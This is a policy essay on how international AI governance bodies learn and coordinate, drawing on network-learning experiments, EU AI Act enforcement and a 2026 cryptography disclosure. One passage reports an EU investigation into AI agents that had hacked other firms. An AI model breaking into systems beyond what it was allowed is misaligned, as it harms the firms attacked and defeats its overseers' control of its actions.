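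Tallberg, Erman and colleagues noted in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that scholars had studied uses of AI more than the emerging system of global rules for it. Three of the six authors, Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, have since collected data on that system. Geith describes the data in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*. They cover international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 and four dimensions of a regime complex. Roughly, scale is the number of institutions, diversity is how much they differ in kind, density is how closely they connect or overlap, and hierarchy is whether some have authority over others.

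The three researchers coded more than a hundred institutions and, according to Guey and colleagues, found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only weak differentiation by function. The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) separately counted 734 AI policy initiatives across 78 countries and regional organisations.

The network model depends on specialist bodies, so it is a problem that the existing ones are only weakly specialized. A hundred bodies that mostly write principles and hold meetings duplicate much of each other's work instead of dividing it. A second laboratory able to test advanced models would add a lot, whereas an eleventh statement on fairness adds very little to the first ten.

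Overlap can still be useful as an experiment. Suppose that any given approach to a problem has a 10% chance of working. If ten bodies try ten unrelated approaches, there is a 65% chance that at least one works, compared with 10% if they all try the same approach. Somebody also has to recognise the success. If a working approach goes unnoticed half the time, the chance of finding one falls from 65% to 40%. Statements of principle make poor experiments because they tend to resemble each other and rarely produce measurable results.

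The dataset ends before the UN created its scientific panel and China launched WAICO. These two bodies have fairly distinct jobs, so the division of work may have improved since then. But *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) still describes the arrangements as new and partly overlapping.

### Copying in climate policy

Climate policy has a longer record, which shows that governments copy one another. Sam Fankhauser, Caterina Gennaioli and Murray Collins, in *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?* (2016), studied climate laws in 66 countries between 1990 and 2013. Countries were more likely to pass such laws when others had already passed similar ones.

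This is evidence that laws spread, which is only part of learning. A government may copy a law because its neighbours have one, voters want one or a donor asks for one, without knowing whether the law cut emissions anywhere.

Voluntary climate schemes were often designed in ways that made it hard for others to learn whether they worked. Katharina and Axel Michaelowa (2017) checked 109 cross-border schemes involving cities, companies and other bodies for four design features: a target for cutting emissions, an incentive to meet it, a baseline to measure from, and a procedure for monitoring and checking the results. Only a small minority of the schemes had most of these features. A city thinking of copying a scheme with no baseline can see that others have joined it, but cannot tell whether it reduced emissions. A government would face the same problem if it copied another country's rule for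 AI developers without any record of incidents before and after the rule took effect.

### Banks that chose their supervisor

Tallberg and colleagues expected forum shopping in AI governance but did not measure it. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, lists ways companies might avoid rules, such as spreading functions across jurisdictions or splitting a system into modules that each stay below a threshold. Paz also concedes that AI regulation is too new, and its data too fragmented, for the kind of analysis researchers can do in education.

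American banking before the 2008 financial crisis is better documented. A bank could change its supervisor by changing its charter, without moving or losing customers. In March 2007 Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, converted its national bank into a savings bank. This moved it from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the companies it supervised. A Senate subcommittee later found that one of them, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office.

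Countrywide's move doesn't prove that its new supervisor was more lenient. A fair comparison needs two supervisors to examine the same banks under the same rules. American law provides this for many state-chartered banks, which state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Because the banks did not choose who examined them each year, a systematic difference between state and federal ratings had to come from the supervisors. Federal supervisors lowered ratings about twice as often as state supervisors. Banks also failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

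In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014), Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that banks that switched supervisors tended to get better ratings from the new one than similar banks did. Supervisors who want to attract banks have a reason to rate them generously.

The lesson applies to AI only where a company can change its examiner without losing its market. A developer can't escape the EU's AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the law applies to what it sells in the EU. But makers of some high-risk systems choose and pay the private body that certifies those systems. Mutual recognition between AI safety institutes would let developers choose their examiner in a similar way, unless governments assigned each developer to an institute. Governments could also copy the banking rotation. If two institutes took turns testing each developer's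 models by the same rules, a lasting gap in their pass rates would show which was more lenient, probably before a failure did.

### When a group agrees too early

Even bodies that want to learn can learn the wrong thing by paying too much attention to each other. David Lazer and Allan Friedman argued this in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), using a simulation of 100 agents, each looking for the best string of 20 ones and zeros out of about a million possibilities. Each digit's value depended on several others, so an agent could reach a string that was far from the best but that no single change would improve.

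In each round, an agent looked at the agents connected to it. If one of them had a better string, the agent copied it. Otherwise the agent changed one digit of its own string and kept the change if the result improved. When every agent could see every other, a good string spread at once and the group did better at first. But the agents then all worked on the same string and soon got stuck. When agents could see only those near them, good strings spread slowly, several different ones lasted longer, and the group did better in the end.

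Kevin Zollman found a similar effect among simulated scientists. His paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they know well. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who think it is probably better try it, and the other two stay with the old one.

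Suppose the new treatment is better, but two trials both go slightly against it. Each such result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The most optimistic researcher started at odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94. After both results the odds are 0.86, a probability of 46%, so even the optimist abandons the new treatment. Nobody is now testing it, and trials of the old one provide no evidence about it, so the group never discovers its mistake. If the optimist had seen only one of the two results, the probability would still be 56% and the trials would continue. The chance that both trials mislead is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

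Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In a ring, each scientist saw the results of two neighbours. In a wheel, one scientist in the ring was also connected to all the others, and in a complete network every scientist saw all the results. Groups in a ring found the better treatment most often and groups in a complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Among all possible networks of six scientists, the success rate ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the slowest networks took at least three times as long as the fastest.

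The hub of the wheel resembles a coordinator with links to every specialist body. The wheel did worse than the ring because a misleading result from the scientist at the hub reached everyone. Across the wider set of networks, though, unequal connections did not predict failure, and the share of possible links that existed mattered most. A coordinator that mainly answers questions should therefore do no special harm in this model. But Zollman's scientists saw only their neighbours' own results, whereas a coordinator usually passes everyone's results to everyone else, which turns the wheel into a complete network.

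### How hard the problem has to be

The new treatment in Zollman's simulations was barely better than the old one, with a success rate of 50.1% compared with 50%. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner reran the model with a wide range of success rates, group sizes and amounts of data (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2016). With six scientists who each made 1,000 attempts per round, raising the better treatment's success rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage over the complete network to about two percentage points. At 53%, the advantage practically disappeared.

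A short calculation shows why. If the true rate is 50.1%, about 46% of batches of 1,000 attempts will produce fewer than 500 successes, wrongly suggesting a rate below 50%. If the true rate is 53%, fewer than 3% will. Such results are then too rare to mislead a whole group, and holding back information only slows everyone down.

The effect also weakened when the scientists collected more data in each round or the group was larger. It never reversed, so sparse networks were slower but no less reliable. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that "decreasing connectivity is a robustly poor recommendation", because a real community rarely knows whether its problem is hard enough for isolation to help, and it has better ways to improve its chances.

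AI testers may be closer to the hard cases than this suggests, because they often make dozens of attempts rather than thousands. A safeguard that stops 60% of attacks on average will stop fewer than half in about 7% of 40-attempt tests. The obvious remedy is to run more attempts, which would help regardless of how many institutes saw the results.

### Experiments with people

Simulated agents follow whatever rule the programmer gives them, so researchers have also tested the idea on people. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), ran 256 online experiments with groups of 16. Each player searched a hidden landscape for the points with the highest payoff and could see what a few others had found. Groups did better in the more efficient of the eight networks tested, where information could reach everyone in fewer steps. This was the opposite of Lazer and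 Friedman's result, even though the problem should have favoured slow networks.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) describes a later experiment, in which data scientists tried to improve a statistical model in 16 competitions. The groups with inefficient networks, where information spread slowly, consistently found better solutions. Participants adopted a solution only if it beat their own.

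How people copy one another may explain much of the disagreement. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, by Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic, reproduced both results by simulating ten networks with different rules for copying. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when members follow the most common solution, and less well-connected ones do better when members copy the best performer. Following the majority slows the spread of a lone good answer, because several members must adopt it before others will copy it. This makes a well-connected network less likely to settle on one answer too soon.

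Governments seldom have a score showing which foreign rule works best. They probably look at what most others have done, or at what the largest market requires. A well-connected network works better when governments follow the majority. Following the largest market has little to do with a rule's quality, and none of these experiments tested it.

Connected bodies can also work together instead of copying one another. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulated groups whose members could either copy a better solution or combine their different skills to work on one together. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of people working alone. Sparse networks did better when members mostly copied, but highly connected networks did better when members mostly collaborated. A government that adopts another's threshold is copying. The American, British and Singaporean institutes were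 collaborating when they read each other's code to find out why their maths scores differed, and the simulation results suggest that close contact helps with that kind of work.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Network Structure, Efficiency, and Performance in WikiProjects* (2018) studied groups of Wikipedia editors who look after articles on a common subject. More decentralised projects performed better, and those whose editors had fewer co-editors performed better and were more efficient. These are correlations, which could arise because good projects attract a different sort of editor. The pattern was also more consistent with editors conforming to those around them than with editors copying their best-performing neighbour.

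### Contact with breaks

All these studies compare networks whose members stay connected throughout. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied the timing of contact instead. They put people in groups of three, gave each person a map of 25 cities and asked them to find the shortest route that visited them all. Everyone tried the same map 17 times. In some groups, members saw each other's routes after every round, in others every third round, and in others never. In a second set of trials, the software also saved each player's best route so far and let them reload it with one click.

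| When members saw each other's routes | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Groups that found it when software saved their best routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups with constant contact had good routes on average but found the best route least often. Groups with no contact found it more often, but their average route was worse. Groups with occasional contact found it at a rate not statistically different from that of groups with no contact, and their average route was as good as that of groups with constant contact.

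With intermittent contact, even players who had the best route improved most in the rounds when they could see the others' routes. A worse route could still contain a good stretch that the leader had missed, and after two rounds apart the routes were different enough for this to happen often.

Saving the best route raised the average quality of routes in all three conditions, but players tried fewer new ones. Success rates were almost equal, so taking breaks no longer gave an advantage. Common guidance for AI evaluators, like the document the Network published in July 2026, may have a similar effect. It should raise the standard of the weaker institutes but could make all of them less inclined to try other methods.

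### What carries over to institutions

The groups in these studies are similar in size to the Network, which has ten members (Zollman's simulated groups had up to about a dozen), but almost everything else is different. The players knew the exact length of every route within moments, whereas an institute may wait years to learn whether its test predicted real attacks, if it learns at all. Seventeen rounds of annual joint exercises would take 17 years. The players also had no ministers, lawyers or commercial secrets, and they all wanted the same thing. The experiments can show how a group of willing learners might go wrong, but they don't help predict whether a government will share a result that embarrasses a company at home.

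These studies also mostly gave every member the same problem. Angere and Olsson (2016) point out that when a group divides a question into parts, its members have to pool their results to answer the whole question. The case for keeping bodies apart therefore applies to several institutes working on the same test, but much less to a laboratory and the regulator waiting for its findings. In *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization*, Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) study teams whose members do separate but related parts of a task, which is closer to the network model. Teams that interacted more were better at refining their work, although the effects were modest.

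Some institutes also have to look for new solutions themselves. In a game similar to the one he ran with Watts, Mason (2011) found that each player did better by using solutions that others had found, but the group did better if players explored. A small institute has a similar incentive, because adopting Britain's or Singapore's test takes far fewer resources than inventing one. If most institutes do this, the Network's ten members will have only two or three ideas among them. The peer review in experimentalist governance would not prevent this by itself, since comparing copies of the same test reveals nothing new.

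A coordinator with a small budget could help by paying one institute to continue a method the others have dropped after a few bad results. In Zollman's example, the group failed because the last person trying the new treatment stopped. Keeping one trial going would have given the group a chance to correct its mistake without limiting what the researchers told each other.

For most joint work on test methods, the experiments support working separately and then comparing results in full. For example, several institutes could each spend two months designing a test for attacks on industrial control software, exchange their code and logs, and then go back to improving their own versions separately. The comparison has to include the weak tests, because they may contain a good task that the best test lacks.

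Laboratories should share warnings the same day rather than wait for the schedule. If one finds that a model already on sale can hack into a factory's computer systems, a two-month delay could do far more harm than a few institutes thinking alike. The others can leave its test code unopened until they have run their own tests.

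## Can a network bind and act in time?

A same-day warning helps only if someone who receives it can order the developer to act, as is possible in the EU. The AI Act divides the work among specialist bodies much as the network model does, but it also links them by law and lets the European Commission fine a company or take its model off the market.

### How the AI Act divides the work

| Body | Main job | Articles |
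|---|---|---|
| AI Office, part of the Commission | Supervises general-purpose models | 64, 88 |
| AI Board, with one representative per member state | Advises the Commission and helps national authorities coordinate | 65, 66 |
| Scientific panel of independent experts | Advises on general-purpose models and warns of dangerous ones | 68, 90 |
| National authorities | Supervise high-risk systems and approve certification bodies | 28, 70, 74 |
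| Certification bodies ("notified bodies") | Check some high-risk systems before sale | 31, 43 |
| European standards organisations | Write technical standards | 40 |

For general-purpose models, only the European Commission can give orders. It can't tell the scientific panel what to conclude, so the evidence comes from something like a network and the orders from something like a hierarchy. The EU also has a general system of rules above the separate units, which Vincent Ostrom admitted neglecting in 1961. A company that thinks an order is unlawful can challenge it in the EU's courts, and whoever loses has to comply with the ruling.

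### From an alert to an order

Suppose the panel suspects that a model on sale in Europe can break into industrial control software with very little human help. The case could then go through five steps:

1. The panel sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" (Article 90). It needs reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and it must set out the facts and its reasons. The AI Office informs the Board before using its powers.
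2. The Commission asks the developer for documents and sets a deadline for the reply (Article 91). The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.
3. After consulting the Board, the AI Office tests the model (Article 92). It can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, and the Commission can demand access to the model and even its source code.
4. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). If the company offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding.
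5. A developer that refuses access or ignores the order faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The panel may include information it has gathered itself, so a finding by the British or Singaporean institute could enter European law this way. But the institute would have to name the model, and the reports on the Network's multilingual and agent exercises did not name the models tested.

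An alert allows the AI Office to act but doesn't require it to, and Articles 90 to 93 set no overall deadline. In a hypothetical case where the panel takes three weeks to agree on its alert, the company takes four to send documents, testing takes six and the argument over remedies takes four, the order would come after 17 weeks. Article 92 lets the AI Office start testing after an alert without waiting for the documents, which would cut the total to 13 weeks. That is still a long time if attackers already know what the model can do.

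The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Two days before the powers began, senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission first used the powers in August, to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports.

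Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms. The article also reports that lawyers disputed how far the AI Act reached. On 6 December, more than four months after the first breach became public, officials were still assessing the companies' replies. Formal probes could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

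Some of this delay comes from using new powers for the first time, and it is fair to question a company before accusing it. But the EU has also had to wait for access to a model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts that wait at three months. A regulator with a legal right to demand a model can still get access well after other people have started using it.

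### When the standards were late

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act relies on different specialists, the standards organisations. It requires these systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law (Article 40). In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025.

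The European standards bodies missed the deadline for the standards meant to support the AI Act. In October 2025 they shortened their procedure so that a draft could skip its final vote if it had passed an earlier one. The next month the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems until it could confirm that standards and other guidance were ready, with a latest possible date for each group of systems. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and chose the Commission's latest possible dates.

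| Part of the Act | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

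One late specialist therefore helped to delay a whole branch of the law by 12 to 16 months, even though the standards organisations had no formal veto. Standards are voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways. But businesses did not want to prepare for rules without knowing how regulators would measure compliance, and certification bodies had little to certify against. The work was sequential, in Thompson's terms, so the slowest organisation limited the speed of the whole process.

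As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations fail to deliver (Article 41). A similar substitute worked for general-purpose models. Independent experts drew up a code of practice in less than a year, which developers can rely on until standards exist (Articles 53, 55 and 56), and the rules for those models started on time. A network that expects some members to be late should have a second way of doing each job, even if it is cruder.

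Fixed dates have their own risk. Under the Commission's original proposal, late standards would have delayed the rules, up to a limit. Now the rules start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, unless legislators postpone them again, which is easier to ask for now that they have done it once.

### The cryptography disclosure

There is no time to amend a timetable in an emergency. Encryption protects payments, messages and software updates by relying on mathematical problems too hard to solve in practice. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards that NIST approved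 to withstand quantum computers.

The public had first heard of the discoveries from the US government three days earlier. The table gives the order of events as far as the companies and agencies have disclosed it.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| "In recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI find the weaknesses and "promptly" report them to the US government |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learns of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels |
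| 2 December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US offices announce that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use |
| 3 December | The NCSC confirms to journalists that the discovery is new and valid |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announce that they made the discoveries |

The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the US government had before it warned the public. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. At least one other company, Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, had received a briefing, according to its chief executive (Soghoian, 2026,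 *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

No international AI body appears in this chain. The joint statement names only the US government as a recipient and does not mention the Network, the UN panel, the OECD or the European AI Office. Someone may have told one of them in confidence, but no public statement documents it. Both countries in the chain have institutes in the Network, but the documented link between them is an older partnership between security agencies.

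The discoveries also did not fit well under the laws on incident reports, because nothing malfunctioned and nobody was attacked. A model's ability to find a flaw in mathematics can be dangerous long before anything happens that legally counts as an incident.

Anthropic handled another finding that week more openly. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. It had first shown the work to the US government and to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Because the research was public, other experts could also examine it, and they concluded that it did not threaten cryptography in use. NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

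Experts had to guess which cryptography the secret discoveries affected. One inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem lay in certain widely used elliptic curves, while Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that RSA, another common method, was affected as well. On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, and a joint statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible, since replacing cryptography takes years, but the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies' statement as an effort to avoid repeating that confusion. The comparison with the lattice research shows how much work a single, prepared message could have saved, but not that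 secrecy was the wrong choice, since publishing the details would have helped attackers.

The most useful preparation was NIST's first set of post-quantum standards, finished in 2024, about two years before the warning. Operators could start moving to them without knowing which older algorithm was weak. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. In Europe, by contrast, late standards held up the AI Act.

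Even so, each organisation kept its own timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their migration to the first half of 2027. The NCSC left its target for the highest-priority systems at the end of 2030. A US executive order from June had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for important systems. NIST, however, announced that it would retire older standards sooner.

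Authority stayed with one government. According to The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026), both companies had continued testing despite a request to stop expanding their encryption research. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had since shut down such work at the AI companies. The agency also proposed that any further research require security clearances and give it a "first look" at the findings. If those rules take effect, the NSA will decide whether an allied agency or an international body hears of the next discovery.

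### Plans filed in advance

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, which Isaak Mengesha published in March 2026, warned that AI companies plan for prevention but not for what happens when it fails. Their safety policies set firm conditions for the company's own actions. A company may promise, for example, to withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready. But a cloud provider, a power company and a regulator have no shared plan for responding if a dangerous model gets out anyway.

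Mengesha thinks this neglect has an economic cause. Preparation benefits everybody, while the company that slows down or keeps staff on standby bears the cost. Vague plans also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would choose the scenarios. For each one, AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in a standard form, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, look for gaps and test them in tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. The scenarios could be public even if the plans were not.

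In the hypothetical case involving control software, a developer might promise to suspend access within a day if an outside laboratory confirmed the attack. A power company might promise to disconnect certain systems once warned. If the developer's plan did not include warning the power company, the registry would reveal that gap before an attacker found it.

Knowing each other's plans also makes cooperation less risky. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who wanted to avoid a catastrophe still invested too little when they did not know where its threshold lay. Suppose ten companies must all suspend a feature for the suspension to work, and one thinks each of the others is 80% likely to do so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all nine act is 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so suspending hardly seems worthwhile. If filed plans raise its estimate for each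 company to 95%, the chance rises to about 63%.

A filed plan raises confidence only if others believe it. Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act, and that good plans count in their favour when they bid for government contracts or public computing power. These incentives need government backing. Without it, companies could file impressive plans that they have neither the staff nor the intention to carry out. Mengesha acknowledges this danger and warns that filed plans could also create false confidence if people treat them as sufficient preparation. A badly chosen set of scenarios could miss risks that spread from one field to another.

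The registry remains a proposal. Its precedents come from other fields. The International Health Regulations, for example, require governments to notify the World Health Organization of possible international health emergencies. This precedent also shows the registry's weakness, because countries' ability to carry out the regulations lags behind their promises. Mengesha responds that a modest system now would do more good than a perfect one later.

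### What Paris and Manchester require

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

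Three weeks later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| | Paris Call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
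| Status in December 2026 | Signed | Proposed |
| Who has agreed | Six countries and ten companies | Nobody yet |
| Outside testing | Promised "where appropriate" | A subject for negotiation |
| Incidents | A promise to share alerts about serious ones, with no deadline | A subject for negotiation |
| Present obligation | A political promise that each signatory interprets | None |

A developer that decided outside testing was inappropriate could say it was keeping its promise under the Paris Call. The cryptography disclosure came less than a month after both companies signed it. Their joint statement does not refer to the Call, and the weaknesses may not count as an incident under it.

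The Manchester Compact could reach further, because the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, and President Trump told the UN in September that his country rejected global control of AI. Britain may have to choose between a text that the United States will sign and one that requires companies to act by a set date. Burnham could impose such duties in Britain in the meantime, as a parliamentary committee urged in September, but he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

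### What would make a network faster

The cryptography case gives some support to Mengesha's argument for standing arrangements. The US government could send Britain a secret warning because a classified channel already existed, with cleared staff at both ends. Governments without such a channel had no public information to act on until 2 December. An AI network could set up its own channel, with a contact at each institute who can receive secret material at any hour and has authority to pass it to the national cyber agency.

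Agreed triggers would remove the argument over whether to send a warning, but they would also cause false alarms. Suppose a network receives 200 reports a year, of which four describe real emergencies. A trigger that is set off by 95% of the real emergencies and 10% of the other reports will go off about 23 times a year, and roughly 20 of those alarms will be false. Governments would soon abandon the trigger if each alarm took a product off the market, but 20 false alarms a year would be acceptable if each only required the developer to keep its logs and join a call within 24 hours.

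Rehearsals are cheap, and they would show who lacks the authority to answer in an emergency. The Network's joint exercises have practised testing, which is useful but took months. In an emergency drill, officials would instead practise deciding what to tell power companies before the test results were complete, who would speak in public, and which facts to keep secret. They could not rehearse every discovery. A drill based on an attack by AI agents would have prepared them for some parts of the cryptography case, such as agreeing on one public message, but not for a weakness in the mathematics itself.

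None of these measures would let the Network suspend a product, but they could help a regulator with that power get the evidence it needs sooner. In Europe, the scientific panel and the AI Office could begin by rehearsing a qualified alert about the control software with national cyber agencies and a developer. They could measure how many days pass before someone is ready to sign an order.
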